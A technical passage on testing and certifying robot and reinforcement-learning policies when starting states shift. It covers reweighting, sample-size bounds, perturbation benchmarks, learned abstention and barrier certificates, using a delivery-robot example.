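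A simulator fitted to the logs can absorb some of this variance. Mandyam and colleagues estimate the average return, meaning the total reward of an episode, as

(average simulated return) + average of (weighted real return − simulated return from the same start).

They fit the simulator on half the logs and compute the correction on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. They assume that the logs and the evaluation have the same known distribution of starts. If the distribution changes, the manufacturer has to simulate episodes from the deployment starts for the first term and multiply each bracket in the second term by the weight of its start. If the manufacturer changes only the first term, the correction still weights the simulator's errors by how often each start appears in the logs.

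In a sepsis simulator with a true average of −0.56, this method gave a 95% interval of −1.45 to −0.26. Weighting without a simulator gave −1.68 to −0.10, and simulation alone gave −0.50 to −0.28, which excludes the true value. In an inventory simulator, the interval was hardly narrower than with weighting alone, and an older method that combines weights with a learned value function did better than both. The guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples, and it requires that the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

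For a single start, the weights also have to come from episodes that began nearby. Mandyam and colleagues compare real and simulated returns from similar starts, then use weighted conformal prediction to put a band around the simulator's answer. They report one start in each of four settings:

| Setting | True value | Simulation alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 2,849 | 2,864 | 322 to 4,825 |
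| Sepsis simulator | −0.40 | −0.12 | −1.36 to 0.54 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,990 | 1,394 | 1,964 to 2,004 |
| Potassium treatment, hospital records | 1 | 0.689 | 0.977 to 1.012 |

All four intervals contain the true value, but four cases are too few to show that such intervals do so 95% of the time. The theorem also applies to the return of one episode, whereas a failure rate is an average over many. If the robot succeeds in 95% of runs from a kerb, an interval containing only "success" covers 95% of outcomes but omits the 5% failure rate the assessor wants to know. For rare failures, the relevant interval is one for the average over a group of similar starts.

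### When to stop reweighting

An assessor should decide whether the old episodes are sufficient before looking at how many of them failed. The first two checks below need only the start records:

1. Average the plain weights. Chance moves the robot's average by about 2% either way, so a value such as 0.8 means that testing missed some deployment starts. No weighting can recover them.
2. Divide the number of episodes by the largest weight, which gives 500 for the robot. If none of 500 episodes failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 3/500, or 0.6%. If the acceptable rate is lower than that, stop and collect new episodes.
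3. Compute the interval for the deployment failure rate. If its upper end is above the acceptable rate, stop here too.

If the acceptable failure rate is 0.1%, the robot fails the second check. If it is 1%, the robot passes the second check but fails the third, because the interval reaches 2.3%. These checks are reliable only if the weights are accurate, so someone should compare the estimated weights with hand counts of the known rare starts. Rare starts account for more than 99% of the variance in the robot's estimate, so new episodes should begin there.

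## Running the system from rare starts and counting failures

When testers choose where each run starts, the unweighted average across runs no longer reflects a mix of starts that would occur naturally. They must therefore decide in advance which starts to use, how many runs each needs and what to compare the results with.

### Groups of starts and numbers of runs

A group of starts is useful if testers can set it up on purpose and count its occurrences in deployment logs. The robot's rare starts could form four groups: dry kerbs, wet kerbs, recoveries on open pavement and recoveries beside a kerb. Within each group, testers should choose exact positions at random from the starts that couriers recorded with the motors off, because otherwise they may use only a few convenient kerbs.

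For a fixed total number of runs, the estimate of the deployment failure rate is most precise when the number in each group is proportional to

(share of deployment) × √(f × (1 − f)),

where f is the group's failure rate. With the robot's two original groups, at 0.05% and 5%, about 71% of runs should begin from rare starts, although only 20% of deployment does. The manufacturer already has 9,900 ordinary runs, so every new run should be a rare one. If the rare failure rate stays near 5%, a thousand of them would cut the standard error of the deployment failure rate from about 0.44 percentage points to 0.13.

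Sometimes the aim is to support a claim such as "fails in at most 1% of runs from a kerb". If the true rate is r, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The claim has 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/r runs:

| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
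| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

To pass reliably, the robot must fail much less often than the claimed limit. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, it would still have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. The testers must also choose the number of runs beforehand. If they restart the count after every failure, any robot that sometimes succeeds will eventually complete 299 clean runs in a row.

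This robot can't pass a zero-failure test from rare starts because its five recorded failures still count, but a retrained robot could. Suppose the retrained robot completes 598 ordinary runs and 99 rare ones without a failure. The 95% upper limits on its failure rates are then 0.5% for ordinary starts and 3% for rare ones. If 20% of deployment starts are rare, the overall limit is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%, with at least 90% confidence because both separate limits have to hold. Only 299 failure-free runs drawn from the deployment mix would support the same 1% limit with 95% confidence, but that result would apply only to that mix. The separate limits can be reused when the mix changes. For example, if rare starts rise to 30% of deployment, the overall limit becomes 1.25% without new runs.

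### Pairing an altered start with an unaltered twin

A run from a kerb can fail because of the kerb or because a pedestrian stepped out. Testers can separate the two causes by running the same scene twice and changing only the start. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulation with GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model. Such a model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

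They prepared 20 episodes of each of four household tasks, such as rinsing a sink. They paired every altered run with an unaltered one that had the same objects, initial state, time limit and random seed, the number that determines the policy's random choices. Without a shared seed, the policy produced different actions in identical scenes. Each pair needs its own seed, though, because reusing one seed throughout would test only one sequence of random choices.

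One alteration moved and turned the robot's base before the run began. The displacements were random, with standard deviations of 2 cm and 2°, 5 cm and 5°, or 10 cm and 10°. The unaltered robot succeeded in 73.8% of runs:

| Typical displacement | Drop in success, percentage points | Pairs that changed from success to failure | Pairs that changed from failure to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm, 2° | 7.5 | 14 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
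| 5 cm, 5° | 15.0 | 19 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| 10 cm, 10° | 26.3 | 24 of 80 | 3 of 80 |

If the displacement had no effect, a pair would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would then occur 29% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 24 to 3 about once in 20,000 times. The result for the smallest displacement is therefore inconclusive, which agrees with the confidence interval that Wang and colleagues calculated by resampling pairs. Pairing reduced the standard error of the 7.5-point drop to about 5.8 points, compared with 7.2 if the two sets of runs had been independent.

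The counts also show changes that an average hides. When Wang and colleagues turned the external camera by up to 2°, the success rate stayed the same, but eight of the 80 pairs changed outcome, four in each direction. The effect also varied by task, as the largest base displacement lowered the success rate by 55 percentage points on rinsing the sink and 5 on soaking a pan, though each figure comes from only 20 pairs.

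Testers should let altered runs continue to the end. Wang and colleagues recorded which step of the task each run reached, and at the largest displacement only a third of the newly failed runs ended before completing the first step. A test that stopped after the first step would have missed most of the new failures.

One study excluded tasks on which the unaltered robot succeeded in fewer than 12 of 20 runs, because a policy that already fails has little room to get worse. Only four of 16 tasks remained. Two other models had one and two successes in 40 unaltered runs, so the results describe a single policy. With a physical robot, it is impossible to make two runs identical except for their starting state. The closest substitute is to alternate runs from the kerb and from open pavement on the same street, within minutes of each other and with the same battery charge.

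### Atari agents in unfamiliar positions

The early evidence comes from Atari video games, a standard test of reinforcement learning in the 2010s. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested agents on 49 games, both from the usual start and from points in a human expert's play. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the median score of DQN, the leading agent at the time, was 93.5% from the usual starts and 47.5% from the human ones. The median for their own agent, Double DQN, fell from 114.7% to 88.4%. The tests also differed in length, with games lasting up to 5 minutes from the usual starts and up to 30 minutes from the human ones.

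Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied one game, Amidar. The player moves along a grid, earns points by covering each line segment for the first time, and dies if it touches any of five enemies. The agent, an improved DQN, started every training game from the same position.

The researchers used two sources of unfamiliar states. Off-policy states are ones the agent could reach but normally doesn't. To produce them, the researchers handed the agent a game that a person or a different agent had been playing, or forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions. Unreachable states are valid positions that no sequence of moves from the normal start can produce, so each one is a support gap by construction. To create these, the researchers rebuilt the game so they could edit the board before play. They filled in up to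 four segments, added a segment, removed or moved enemies, or put the player somewhere else.

In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, even though it left less of the board to cover. Filled segments and new player positions did the most harm overall. The agent mostly stood still and often died without covering any segment. From the normal start, its estimates of future reward had small errors and were about as often too low as too high. In off-policy and unreachable states, it overestimated its future reward, so its estimates would have been a poor warning of failure.

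Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of altered board to check whether the boards were harder. The agent trained with random player positions earned 90% of the normal reward and the one trained with filled segments earned 77%, so a capable player could do well on both. The agent trained without enemies earned only 14%, which makes the comparison for those boards hard to interpret.

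Randomizing the player's position nearly isolates the effect of the starting state, because the rules, controls and graphics stay the same. But the test covers only one game and one family of agents from 2018. The normal start was also a single fixed position, so a policy trained from many starts may cope better.

### Robot arms that begin in a different pose

Later experiments found the same weakness in much larger models. LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested published vision-language-action models on these tasks, changing one aspect at a time. To change the start, they added random offsets to the arm's initial joint angles, with magnitudes of 0.1 to 0.5 (about 6° to 29° if the unit is radians).

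| Model | Standard tasks | Changed starting pose | Changed camera position | Changed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 79.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | 59.7% | 85.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% | 4.3% | 59.1% |
| pi-0-fast | 85.5% | 24.8% | 66.4% | 73.0% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 31.0% |

The first three models score within three points of each other on standard tasks, but up to 44 points apart when they start from changed poses. A high score from standard starts is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do from other starts.

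Newer models have narrowed the gap but haven't closed it. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the robot model ABot-M0 on the standard tasks, then ran it on LIBERO-Plus with no further training. It succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 standard runs (96.75%) and in 942 of 1,550 runs from changed poses (60.77%). The sampling error on the second figure is only about 2.4 points either way. Ma and colleagues ran each variant once, so they can't tell which poses fail reliably and which fail by chance. They accidentally had duplicate results for 101 variants across the whole benchmark, and three of those variants succeeded once and failed once.

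*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies on eight tasks, making some changes before the run and others during it. In runs with changes to the robot's initial state and calibration, pi-0 succeeded 19.2% of the time. LingBot-VA, a 2026 model that also predicts how the scene will develop, succeeded 98.3% of the time, almost the same as its 98.5% on unaltered tasks. These scores aren't comparable with those from LIBERO-Plus. OpenVLA-OFT scored 66.5% on LIBERO-Pro2.0 and 37.2% on LIBERO-Plus, so the changes in LIBERO-Pro2.0 were probably milder.

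LingBot-VA did far worse when it had to replan after a disturbance mid-run. It succeeded in about 1% of cases, while pi-0.5, a successor to pi-0, succeeded in about 66%. For the delivery robot, this is a reason to test kerbs and manual recoveries separately, since a policy that handles an unusual position may still be unable to continue after something goes wrong.

Returning a robot to its earlier position does not necessarily help either. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared carrying on after a disturbance with first moving the arm back to its previous pose. Moving the arm back changed average success by less than three points for four of five policies, but lowered it by 31.6 points for the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT.

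A policy can fail far more often under two changes together than under either one alone. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.6% of runs with one change to the task conditions and in 94.2% with one change to the surroundings. If the two had acted independently, it would have succeeded in about 65% of runs with both, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. Success rates for four other policies fell sharply in the same way. Tests on dry kerbs and wet pavement therefore can't replace tests on wet kerbs. The number of runs needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features make 45 pairs, and showing a failure rate below 5% for each pair takes at least 2,655 runs. The deployment sample can reduce this number by showing which combinations occur.

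### What the success rates mix together

Changing a robot arm's starting pose gives the arm a different path to follow, may require more time, and changes the view from a wrist camera. A low score could mean that the policy misreads the new image, that it has learned a fixed sequence of movements that only works from one place, or that the task has become harder for any policy. Training a second policy on the altered starts, as Witty and colleagues did, helps to rule out the last explanation. To separate the other two, testers could change the pose while feeding the policy the old image, then change the image while keeping the old pose.

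The researchers also chose how far to move the arm and how often, so the score of 60.77% estimates the success rate under their mix of poses, not the success rate in deployment. In the notation of the earlier bounds, these experiments help estimate f, the failure probability from each start, but not P, the probability that each start will occur in deployment.

All these benchmarks measure whether the robot completes its task, not whether it is safe. Suppose the delivery robot runs 100 times from a kerb, delivers 60 parcels, stops and waits for help 39 times and drives into traffic once. Its success rate is 60% and its rate of dangerous failure is 1%. As with a reward that leaves out collisions, a robot can score higher while causing more harm, and it can deliver a parcel after hitting someone. Testers should therefore record at least whether the robot finished, whether it stopped safely and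 whether it caused or nearly caused harm, and calculate a separate limit for each outcome.

Simulations can also miss failures with physical causes they don't model, such as a wheel catching on a broken kerbstone. Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues ran their pose and position tests entirely in simulation. Simulators are useful for finding bad starts with less time and equipment, but the final count should include physical runs from those starts, at low speed and with a person ready to intervene.

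### Robustness to one change and not another

The LIBERO-Plus results also show why a policy shouldn't get a general label such as "robust". Of the models that Fei and colleagues tested, UniVLA did best from changed poses but was among the worst with a changed camera position, succeeding in 4.3% of runs. Pi-0-fast did best with a changed camera position but succeeded in only 24.8% of runs from changed poses.

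Wibowo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much simpler setting. They trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, in Gridworld, a small environment made of squares, and changed one part of the interaction at a time while learning continued. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which part changed, and none was best throughout. They conclude that a claim of robustness should specify which part changed and when.

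They score the immediate loss after a change separately from the later recovery. Both matter for a policy that keeps learning. The delivery robot's policy is fixed after release and can't recover by learning, so only the immediate loss is relevant. An algorithm that ranks first because it relearns quickly could be a poor choice for such a robot.

Wibowo and colleagues also reviewed a selection of earlier studies, none of which tested a change in the observation mechanism or in how the hardware carries out the policy. An assessor who reads that a method has "passed distribution-shift tests" should therefore check whether those tests varied the starting states.

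### A certificate for tasks that nobody has tested

Three hundred runs without a failure at one kerb show that the robot can handle that kerb, but they provide little evidence about other kerbs, because the runs are independent only once the kerb is fixed. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives a certificate that accounts for both the limited number of places and the limited number of runs in each.

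They call each environment a task. Tasks can differ in their starting conditions, dynamics or goals, so every kerb in a city could be one. The user chooses a required performance B, such as a 95% success rate. The safety level is the probability that a randomly drawn task meets the requirement:

safety level = probability, over tasks, that the policy's true performance is at least B

The testers sample n tasks and run the policy several times on each. They use the runs to compute a lower confidence limit for the policy's true performance on each task. They then combine these limits to conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that the safety level on new tasks is at least 1 − ε.

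For example, the requirement might be that the robot fails less than 5% of the time at a kerb. Testers first pick 59 kerbs at random. If fewer than 95% of all kerbs met the requirement, the chance that all 59 did would be below 5%. The testers then run the robot 138 times at each of the 59 kerbs. If it never fails, they can say with 95% confidence that all 59 meet the requirement. The two steps take 8,142 runs in total and give at least 90% confidence that at least 95% of all kerbs meet the requirement. This is more informative than an average failure rate of 5%, which would allow the robot to fail every time at one kerb in 20.

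Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that has to take five steps without slipping. The chance p of slipping on each step varies between tasks. The true success rate on a task is (1 − p)⁵, so they can check the certificate against it. With 250 sampled tasks, 1,000 runs on each and 99% confidence, the certified safety level is slightly below the true one. The number of samples doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is, so the method suits large neural networks, but 250,000 runs are realistic only in a simulator.

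The certificate allows any distribution of tasks, even an unknown one, but new tasks must come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. A certificate based on one city's kerbs therefore doesn't cover a robot on another city's kerbs. The density-ratio bound can extend the certificate if the assessor knows how the mix of tasks will change. If no kind of task becomes more than C times as common, the share of tasks that miss the requirement is at most C × ε. With ε = 5% and the delivery robot's ratio of 20, this bound is 100%, so the certificate would guarantee nothing. Sampling the tasks from the deployment mix avoids this problem.

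Testers can watch only the first part of a run with no time limit, so performance measured on that part must also never be higher than performance on the whole run. Reaching the goal meets this condition because a robot that has arrived can't lose that success later, but avoiding collisions doesn't, because the robot may still hit someone after the testers stop watching. A certificate for avoiding harm therefore needs a fixed time limit and covers only runs of that length.

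### Language models that start in the middle of something

For an agent built on a language model, the starting state includes the whole context (its instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier actions and any files or images it has received) and the state of the outside world. Two runs with the same request can therefore begin from very different states.

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model, to control a robot arm by trial and error in simulation. Both parts of the start matter in this case. In each round the model receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons in text and chooses where the arm should go next. Earlier rounds stay in the context.

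The trained model succeeded in 74.4% of standard LIBERO runs. Its success rate fell by only 12.2 points on LIBERO-Plus as a whole, but changing the starting pose lowered it by 36.5 points, to about 38%, the largest drop from any change. The model performed fairly well in familiar scenes with instructions for a different task, succeeding 57.4% of the time against 0.75% for pi-0.5. Reasoning about new instructions evidently didn't make it as good at handling new poses.

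On LIBERO's long tasks, 33% of runs ended because the context reached its limit of 256,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). Those runs began with an almost empty context, so a model that took over a half-finished task with 100,000 tokens of history would probably run out more often. Tang and colleagues also report that success on harder tasks depended on a detailed description of the robot in the instructions. An assessor should therefore treat the instructions as part of the start, and a customer who rewrites them has changed the start distribution.

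Testers can adapt the human-starts method from Atari to such an agent. They collect records of real tasks, with permission and without personal details, and cut each one at a random point. The new model receives everything up to the cut and continues from there. The records supply realistic starts in roughly their natural proportions, and testers can add cases from rare groups, such as very long histories or tasks in which an earlier action failed. To find out whether the history causes failures, they can pair each case with a second version that has the same files and remaining work but only a short summary of what came before.

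The history in such a replay came from an older model or a person, and the new model might never have taken those steps. Witty and colleagues created the same situation when they handed one agent another agent's game. The replay is a fair test if the new model will take over unfinished work, for instance after an upgrade. Otherwise, it may include states the new model would have avoided and omit states its own actions would lead to.

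Ten cuts from one conversation are not ten independent tests, so 3,000 conversations with ten cuts each may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent runs. If none of them leads to a failure, that supports a failure rate of at most about 0.1%. When testers generate only the next action after each cut, this bound applies only to that action. To measure the failure rate for the whole task, testers must run the agent to the end, with working copies of the tools it would use.

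Tang and colleagues' experiments don't measure the effect of an inherited history, because every run began with a fresh context. The 36.5-point loss came from changing the physical start for one model, so it can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant or programming agent would fail when it takes over someone else's work.

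## Refusing or handing over unfamiliar starts

A manufacturer that finds its robot handles starts beside kerbs poorly can let the robot decline them and hand them to a person. This approach, called abstention, can preserve a guarantee however far the deployment starts have shifted, because the guarantee only has to hold for the starts the system accepts.

Suppose the delivery robot has a gate, a component that checks each start before the motors turn on. The gate catches 90% of rare starts and wrongly stops 1% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 deployment starts, it accepts 200 of the 2,000 rare ones and 7,920 of the 8,000 ordinary ones. If the robot fails from 5% of rare starts and 0.05% of ordinary ones, it fails about 10 times from the accepted rare starts and 4 times from the accepted ordinary ones. That is 14 failures in 8,120 accepted starts, or about 0.17%, compared with 1.04% without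 the gate. However, the gate refuses 1,880 starts, about 19% of the total.

The 0.17% figure holds only if the rare starts the gate misses are no harder than those it catches. They may well be harder, since the policy will probably also miss a worn kerb that the gate misses. If all 100 expected failures from rare starts came from the 200 that the gate accepts, the failure rate per accepted start would be 1.28%, higher than with no gate. Testers therefore have to run the robot from rare starts that the gate has accepted.

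### Learning what to refuse

This gate works only because someone already knew about kerbs and recoveries. In PQ learning, an algorithm instead learns from data which inputs to refuse. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) for yes-or-no rules, such as one that decides whether the robot can safely turn on the spot. The learner receives labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs. It returns a rule h and a set S, uses h on inputs in S, and refuses the rest. P and Q are the paper's letters for the training and deployment distributions, the reverse of the notation in the earlier bounds.

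A PQ learner has to satisfy one condition with probability at least 1 − δ, for any two distributions and any true rule in a known class:

(share of deployment inputs that it accepts and gets wrong) + (share of training inputs that it refuses) ≤ ε

The first share is a fraction of all deployment inputs, not only the accepted ones. A learner that accepts 1% of deployment inputs and gets a tenth of those wrong therefore has an error share of only 0.1%.

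The learner needs the option to refuse because training data from open pavement doesn't determine what to do beside a kerb. It needs the unlabelled deployment inputs because even a very accurate rule makes some mistakes, and deployment might keep repeating an input that the rule gets wrong, even though each copy looks normal on its own.

Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. They trained on eight lower-case letters and tested on two deployment sets. Half of each set was ordinary letters, and the other half was capitals in one set and near-copies of eight misclassified images in the other. SelectiveNet, an existing method that learns what to refuse from training data alone, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals and 77% on the set with near-copies. A simple classifier trained to separate training images from deployment images handled both sets, and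 most of the images it refused were capitals or near-copies.

### How Rejectron works

Their main algorithm, Rejectron, looks for questions that the training data leave open:

1. Fit a rule h to the labelled training inputs.
2. Search the same class for a rule c that agrees with h on every training input and contradicts it on as many accepted deployment inputs as possible.
3. If c contradicts h on more than a share ε of the deployment sample, refuse every input on which the two disagree, and go back to step 2.
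4. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything that remains.

In the earlier example, where training included only ordinary starts, h might be "always safe" and c might be "safe unless beside a kerb", so Rejectron would refuse the starts beside kerbs.

Step 2 needs only an ordinary training algorithm. With n training inputs and n deployment inputs, engineers label each accepted deployment input with the opposite of h's answer and add n + 1 copies of each training input, labeled with h's answer. One mistake on a training input then adds n + 1 errors, more than fitting all the deployment inputs could avoid. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

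The limit on errors follows from the stopping condition. The true rule belongs to the class and agrees with h on the training data, so it is always a candidate for c. If h were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a share ε of the sample, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and Rejectron would not have stopped.

Every c agrees with h on all the training inputs, so Rejectron never refuses any of them. With enough training inputs, it is therefore unlikely to refuse many new inputs from the same distribution.

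Neither argument compares the training and deployment distributions, which is why the guarantee allows any shift in the inputs. It holds even against an adversary who studies h and then picks the deployment inputs. For a class with VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, errors are at most 2ε* and refusals of training inputs at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d × ln(2n) / n) + 8 × ln(16/δ) / n.

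At the robot's scale, with d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, ε* is 29%, so the theorem allows errors on up to 57% of deployment inputs. Getting ε* down to 0.1% would take about 1.8 billion inputs of each kind. Better analysis can't greatly improve these numbers in general, because for some classes no learner can bring errors plus refusals below a constant times √(d/n), however many unlabelled inputs it has. Without a shift, the error would shrink like d/n.

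### What the guarantee leaves open

PQ learning limits refusals of training inputs but sets no fixed limit on refusals in deployment. If the robot moves to a district unlike anything in its training data, refusing every start may be the right answer. Goldwasser and colleagues do show that

share refused in deployment ≤ share refused in training + TV,

where TV is the total variation distance. The gate refuses 1.9% of starts under the training mix, so this bound is 20.9% in deployment, close to the actual 18.8%.

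However, Rejectron would not have produced that gate. The rare starts were 1% of the test record, so a learner that may refuse only 0.1% of training inputs can refuse at most a tenth of the rare starts. Like the conformal p-values for single starts, Rejectron can catch an untested tram track but not a familiar but difficult kerb, so the manufacturer needs a separate rule for kerbs.

The guarantee also assumes that each input has one correct answer and that some rule in the class gets every answer right. If the rule is meant to predict failure, a robot that fails 5% of the time from the same kerb breaks this assumption. When the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs in both training and deployment, no learner can guarantee error and refusal rates that are both below √(η/8), which is 1.1% for η = 0.1%.

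*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias et al., 2026) gives the sharpest known version of this trade-off between refusals and errors. Suppose the same rule is best in both training and deployment, and is wrong on 0.1% of inputs in each. The bound on deployment errors is then about 2.1% if the learner may refuse 10% of training inputs, and about 20% if it may refuse only 1%.

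Computing time is another obstacle, since Rejectron assumes an algorithm that always finds the best rule in the class. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that without assumptions about the training distribution, PQ learning is probably intractable even for rules that check whether several features are all present. Their method is for known training distributions, such as independent random bits. It repeatedly finds a region that is much more common in deployment than in training and refuses inputs from that region. It makes this comparison separately for inputs that h labels "yes" and those it labels "no". For rules that list alternative combinations of features, this reduces the computing time from exponential to slightly worse than polynomial in the size of the list.

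Refusals can also affect some people more than others. A robot that refuses to cross kerbs, for example, might stop serving the streets that have them. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning where such uneven effects would be harmful, and recommend collecting more representative data instead.

### Stopping partway through an episode

Some problems arise only after the robot has set off. *Learning When to Stop* extends Rejectron to whole episodes with the algorithm SeqRejectron. The learner receives demonstrations from the training environment that include the expert's actions, and recordings of the same expert in the deployment environment that show only the states. For the robot, the recordings could be videos of human operators steering it through the new district. The two environments may differ in any way in their dynamics, which are formally defined to include the distribution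 of starting states.

SeqRejectron keeps every policy that matches all the demonstrated actions, picks one to run, and chooses a small group of the others as validators. The robot follows the chosen policy until any validator would take a different action, and then it stops.

The expert's own policy is one of the matching ones, but nobody knows which, so the validators have to disagree no later than any possible expert would. A small group of validators is enough. If we draw 100 policies independently from the same pool and call one the expert and the other 99 validators, then by symmetry the chance that the expert is the only one to disagree first is at most 1 in 100. The minimax theorem from game theory then gives a way to draw validators that achieves this bound against every possible expert, whatever the episode length or number of policies.

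Running Rejectron separately at each step would also work, but it would need about H² times as much data, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 200 steps, that is 40,000 times as much. SeqRejectron avoids this because it evaluates the whole run up to the first departure from the expert, before mistakes can compound.

The paper proves upper limits on how often the policy stops in the training environment and on its extra cost before stopping in deployment, as a share of the largest possible total cost. Both limits shrink like √(log(number of policies)/n), where n is the number of recordings of each kind. With a million candidate policies, 100,000 recordings of each kind and 95% confidence, one choice of settings gives limits of 3.9% for stopping and 22% for extra cost. Like Rejectron's guarantee, these limits are far too loose to certify a failure rate of 0.1%.

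When policies are stochastic, a single disagreement between their actions is weak evidence that the policies differ, so SeqRejectron adds up the differences between their action probabilities over the run and stops when the total passes a threshold. Its guarantees need more demonstrations in this case. Even with one step per episode, reaching accuracy ε can take a number proportional to 1/ε³.

The experiment used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task. The training environment had no wind and only a weak random push at the start. Deployment added wind and a stronger push. Each of the 20 trials used 30 recordings of each kind and three validators, which the researchers chose with a shortcut instead of the full game. With a suitable threshold, the policy almost never handed over to the expert in training but often did in deployment, which made it perform better than plain cloning.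 Because the wind and the push changed together, the result doesn't show how well the method would detect new starts without the added wind.

### Barrier certificates

An assessor can also settle in advance which starts to accept. A barrier certificate does this with a stricter kind of barrier function B. The version in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) has three conditions:

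- B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted start.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B(x′) ≤ λ(x) × B(x) whenever the controller moves the system from a state x that is not unsafe to the next state x′, where λ(x) is never negative.

If B starts at or below zero, the third condition keeps it at or below zero at every later step. All unsafe states have a positive B, so the system never reaches one. Unlike the earlier probabilistic barrier function, this certificate either covers a start completely or not at all.

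For a robot near a drop, B could be its braking distance minus its distance to the edge. A robot at rest 10 cm from the edge has B = −10 cm. If the robot brakes fully when B reaches zero, both distances shrink by the same amount, so B stays at zero and the robot stops in time.

Now suppose the policy takes over when the robot is 30 cm from the edge, moving at 1 m/s, and needs 50 cm to stop. B starts at +20 cm, and full braking only keeps it there, so the robot goes over the edge. The third condition allows this because it lets a positive B stay positive. Under a related condition for continuous time, a system that starts outside the safe set eventually moves towards it, as Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) recall in *V-OCBF*, but it can crash on the way.

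Changes after certification can also remove starts from the covered set. *Localized Certificate Repair* handles unsafe regions that appear only at deployment, such as new roadworks, by repairing the certificate near them and keeping the original elsewhere. The proof requires every permitted start to lie in the unaffected part, so the repaired certificate can cover a robot that drives up to the roadworks but not one that starts beside them.

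### Certificates from samples

B is often a neural network, and verifying it means checking the conditions over infinitely many states. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) divides the state space into regions where the network is linear and checks each one. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the check into training by computing bounds on the network's output over sets of states. If the training loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid. Both methods prove safety for a model of the system, so the guarantee depends on the model being accurate.

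*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) enforces the conditions only at randomly chosen states, which takes less computation than enforcing them everywhere but gives a weaker guarantee. With high confidence, any region where the conditions fail is small, but the bound on the system's success is valid only if they hold everywhere.

"Small" also depends on where the samples came from. If they follow the robot's test record, the density-ratio bound means that a region with 0.1% of the sampled starts could hold up to 2% of deployment starts. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, covers two alternatives to purely statistical guarantees. One uses known structure in the system, and the other uses a limit on how fast the conditions can change between samples. For example, if a condition holds at a sample with a margin of 0.05 and changes by at most 1 per metre,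 it also holds within 5 cm of that sample.

Some methods also assume part of what an assessor wants to find out. For example, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* assumes that some starting states are safe and grows its barrier region outward from them.

Tayal and colleagues learn a barrier entirely from recorded runs. Their B is positive in safe states, and they train it so that a state's score exceeds neither its own distance from failure nor the next state's score. They use only recorded transitions to avoid guessing about unrecorded actions, and they give extra weight to transitions that turned out well. A filter then changes the policy's action as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition.

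In a simulated task of steering around an obstacle, a cloned policy was safe in 48.9% of episodes without the filter and 98.3% with it. Replacing the filter's learned dynamics model with the true dynamics raised this to 99.5%. The method's proof holds only for an exact barrier and exact dynamics, and Tayal and colleagues say that their learned barrier is not a verified certificate.

### Certificates as a test of generalisation

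Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, use a certificate to compare policies on new tasks. They study families of tasks in which the start, the goal or both shift by a fixed amount from one task to the next, such as a car that begins one unit further left each time. The certificate's value must be non-negative at safe states along demonstrated runs, fall at every step until the goal, fall from one task to the next, and be negative at unsafe states.

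They trained a neural network to meet these conditions on the first four or five tasks of each family. Then they ran several algorithms on 6 or 15 unseen tasks and counted the states where each one broke a condition. Algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. Obstacles caused the most difficulty, with violations at over 90% of states in some runs.

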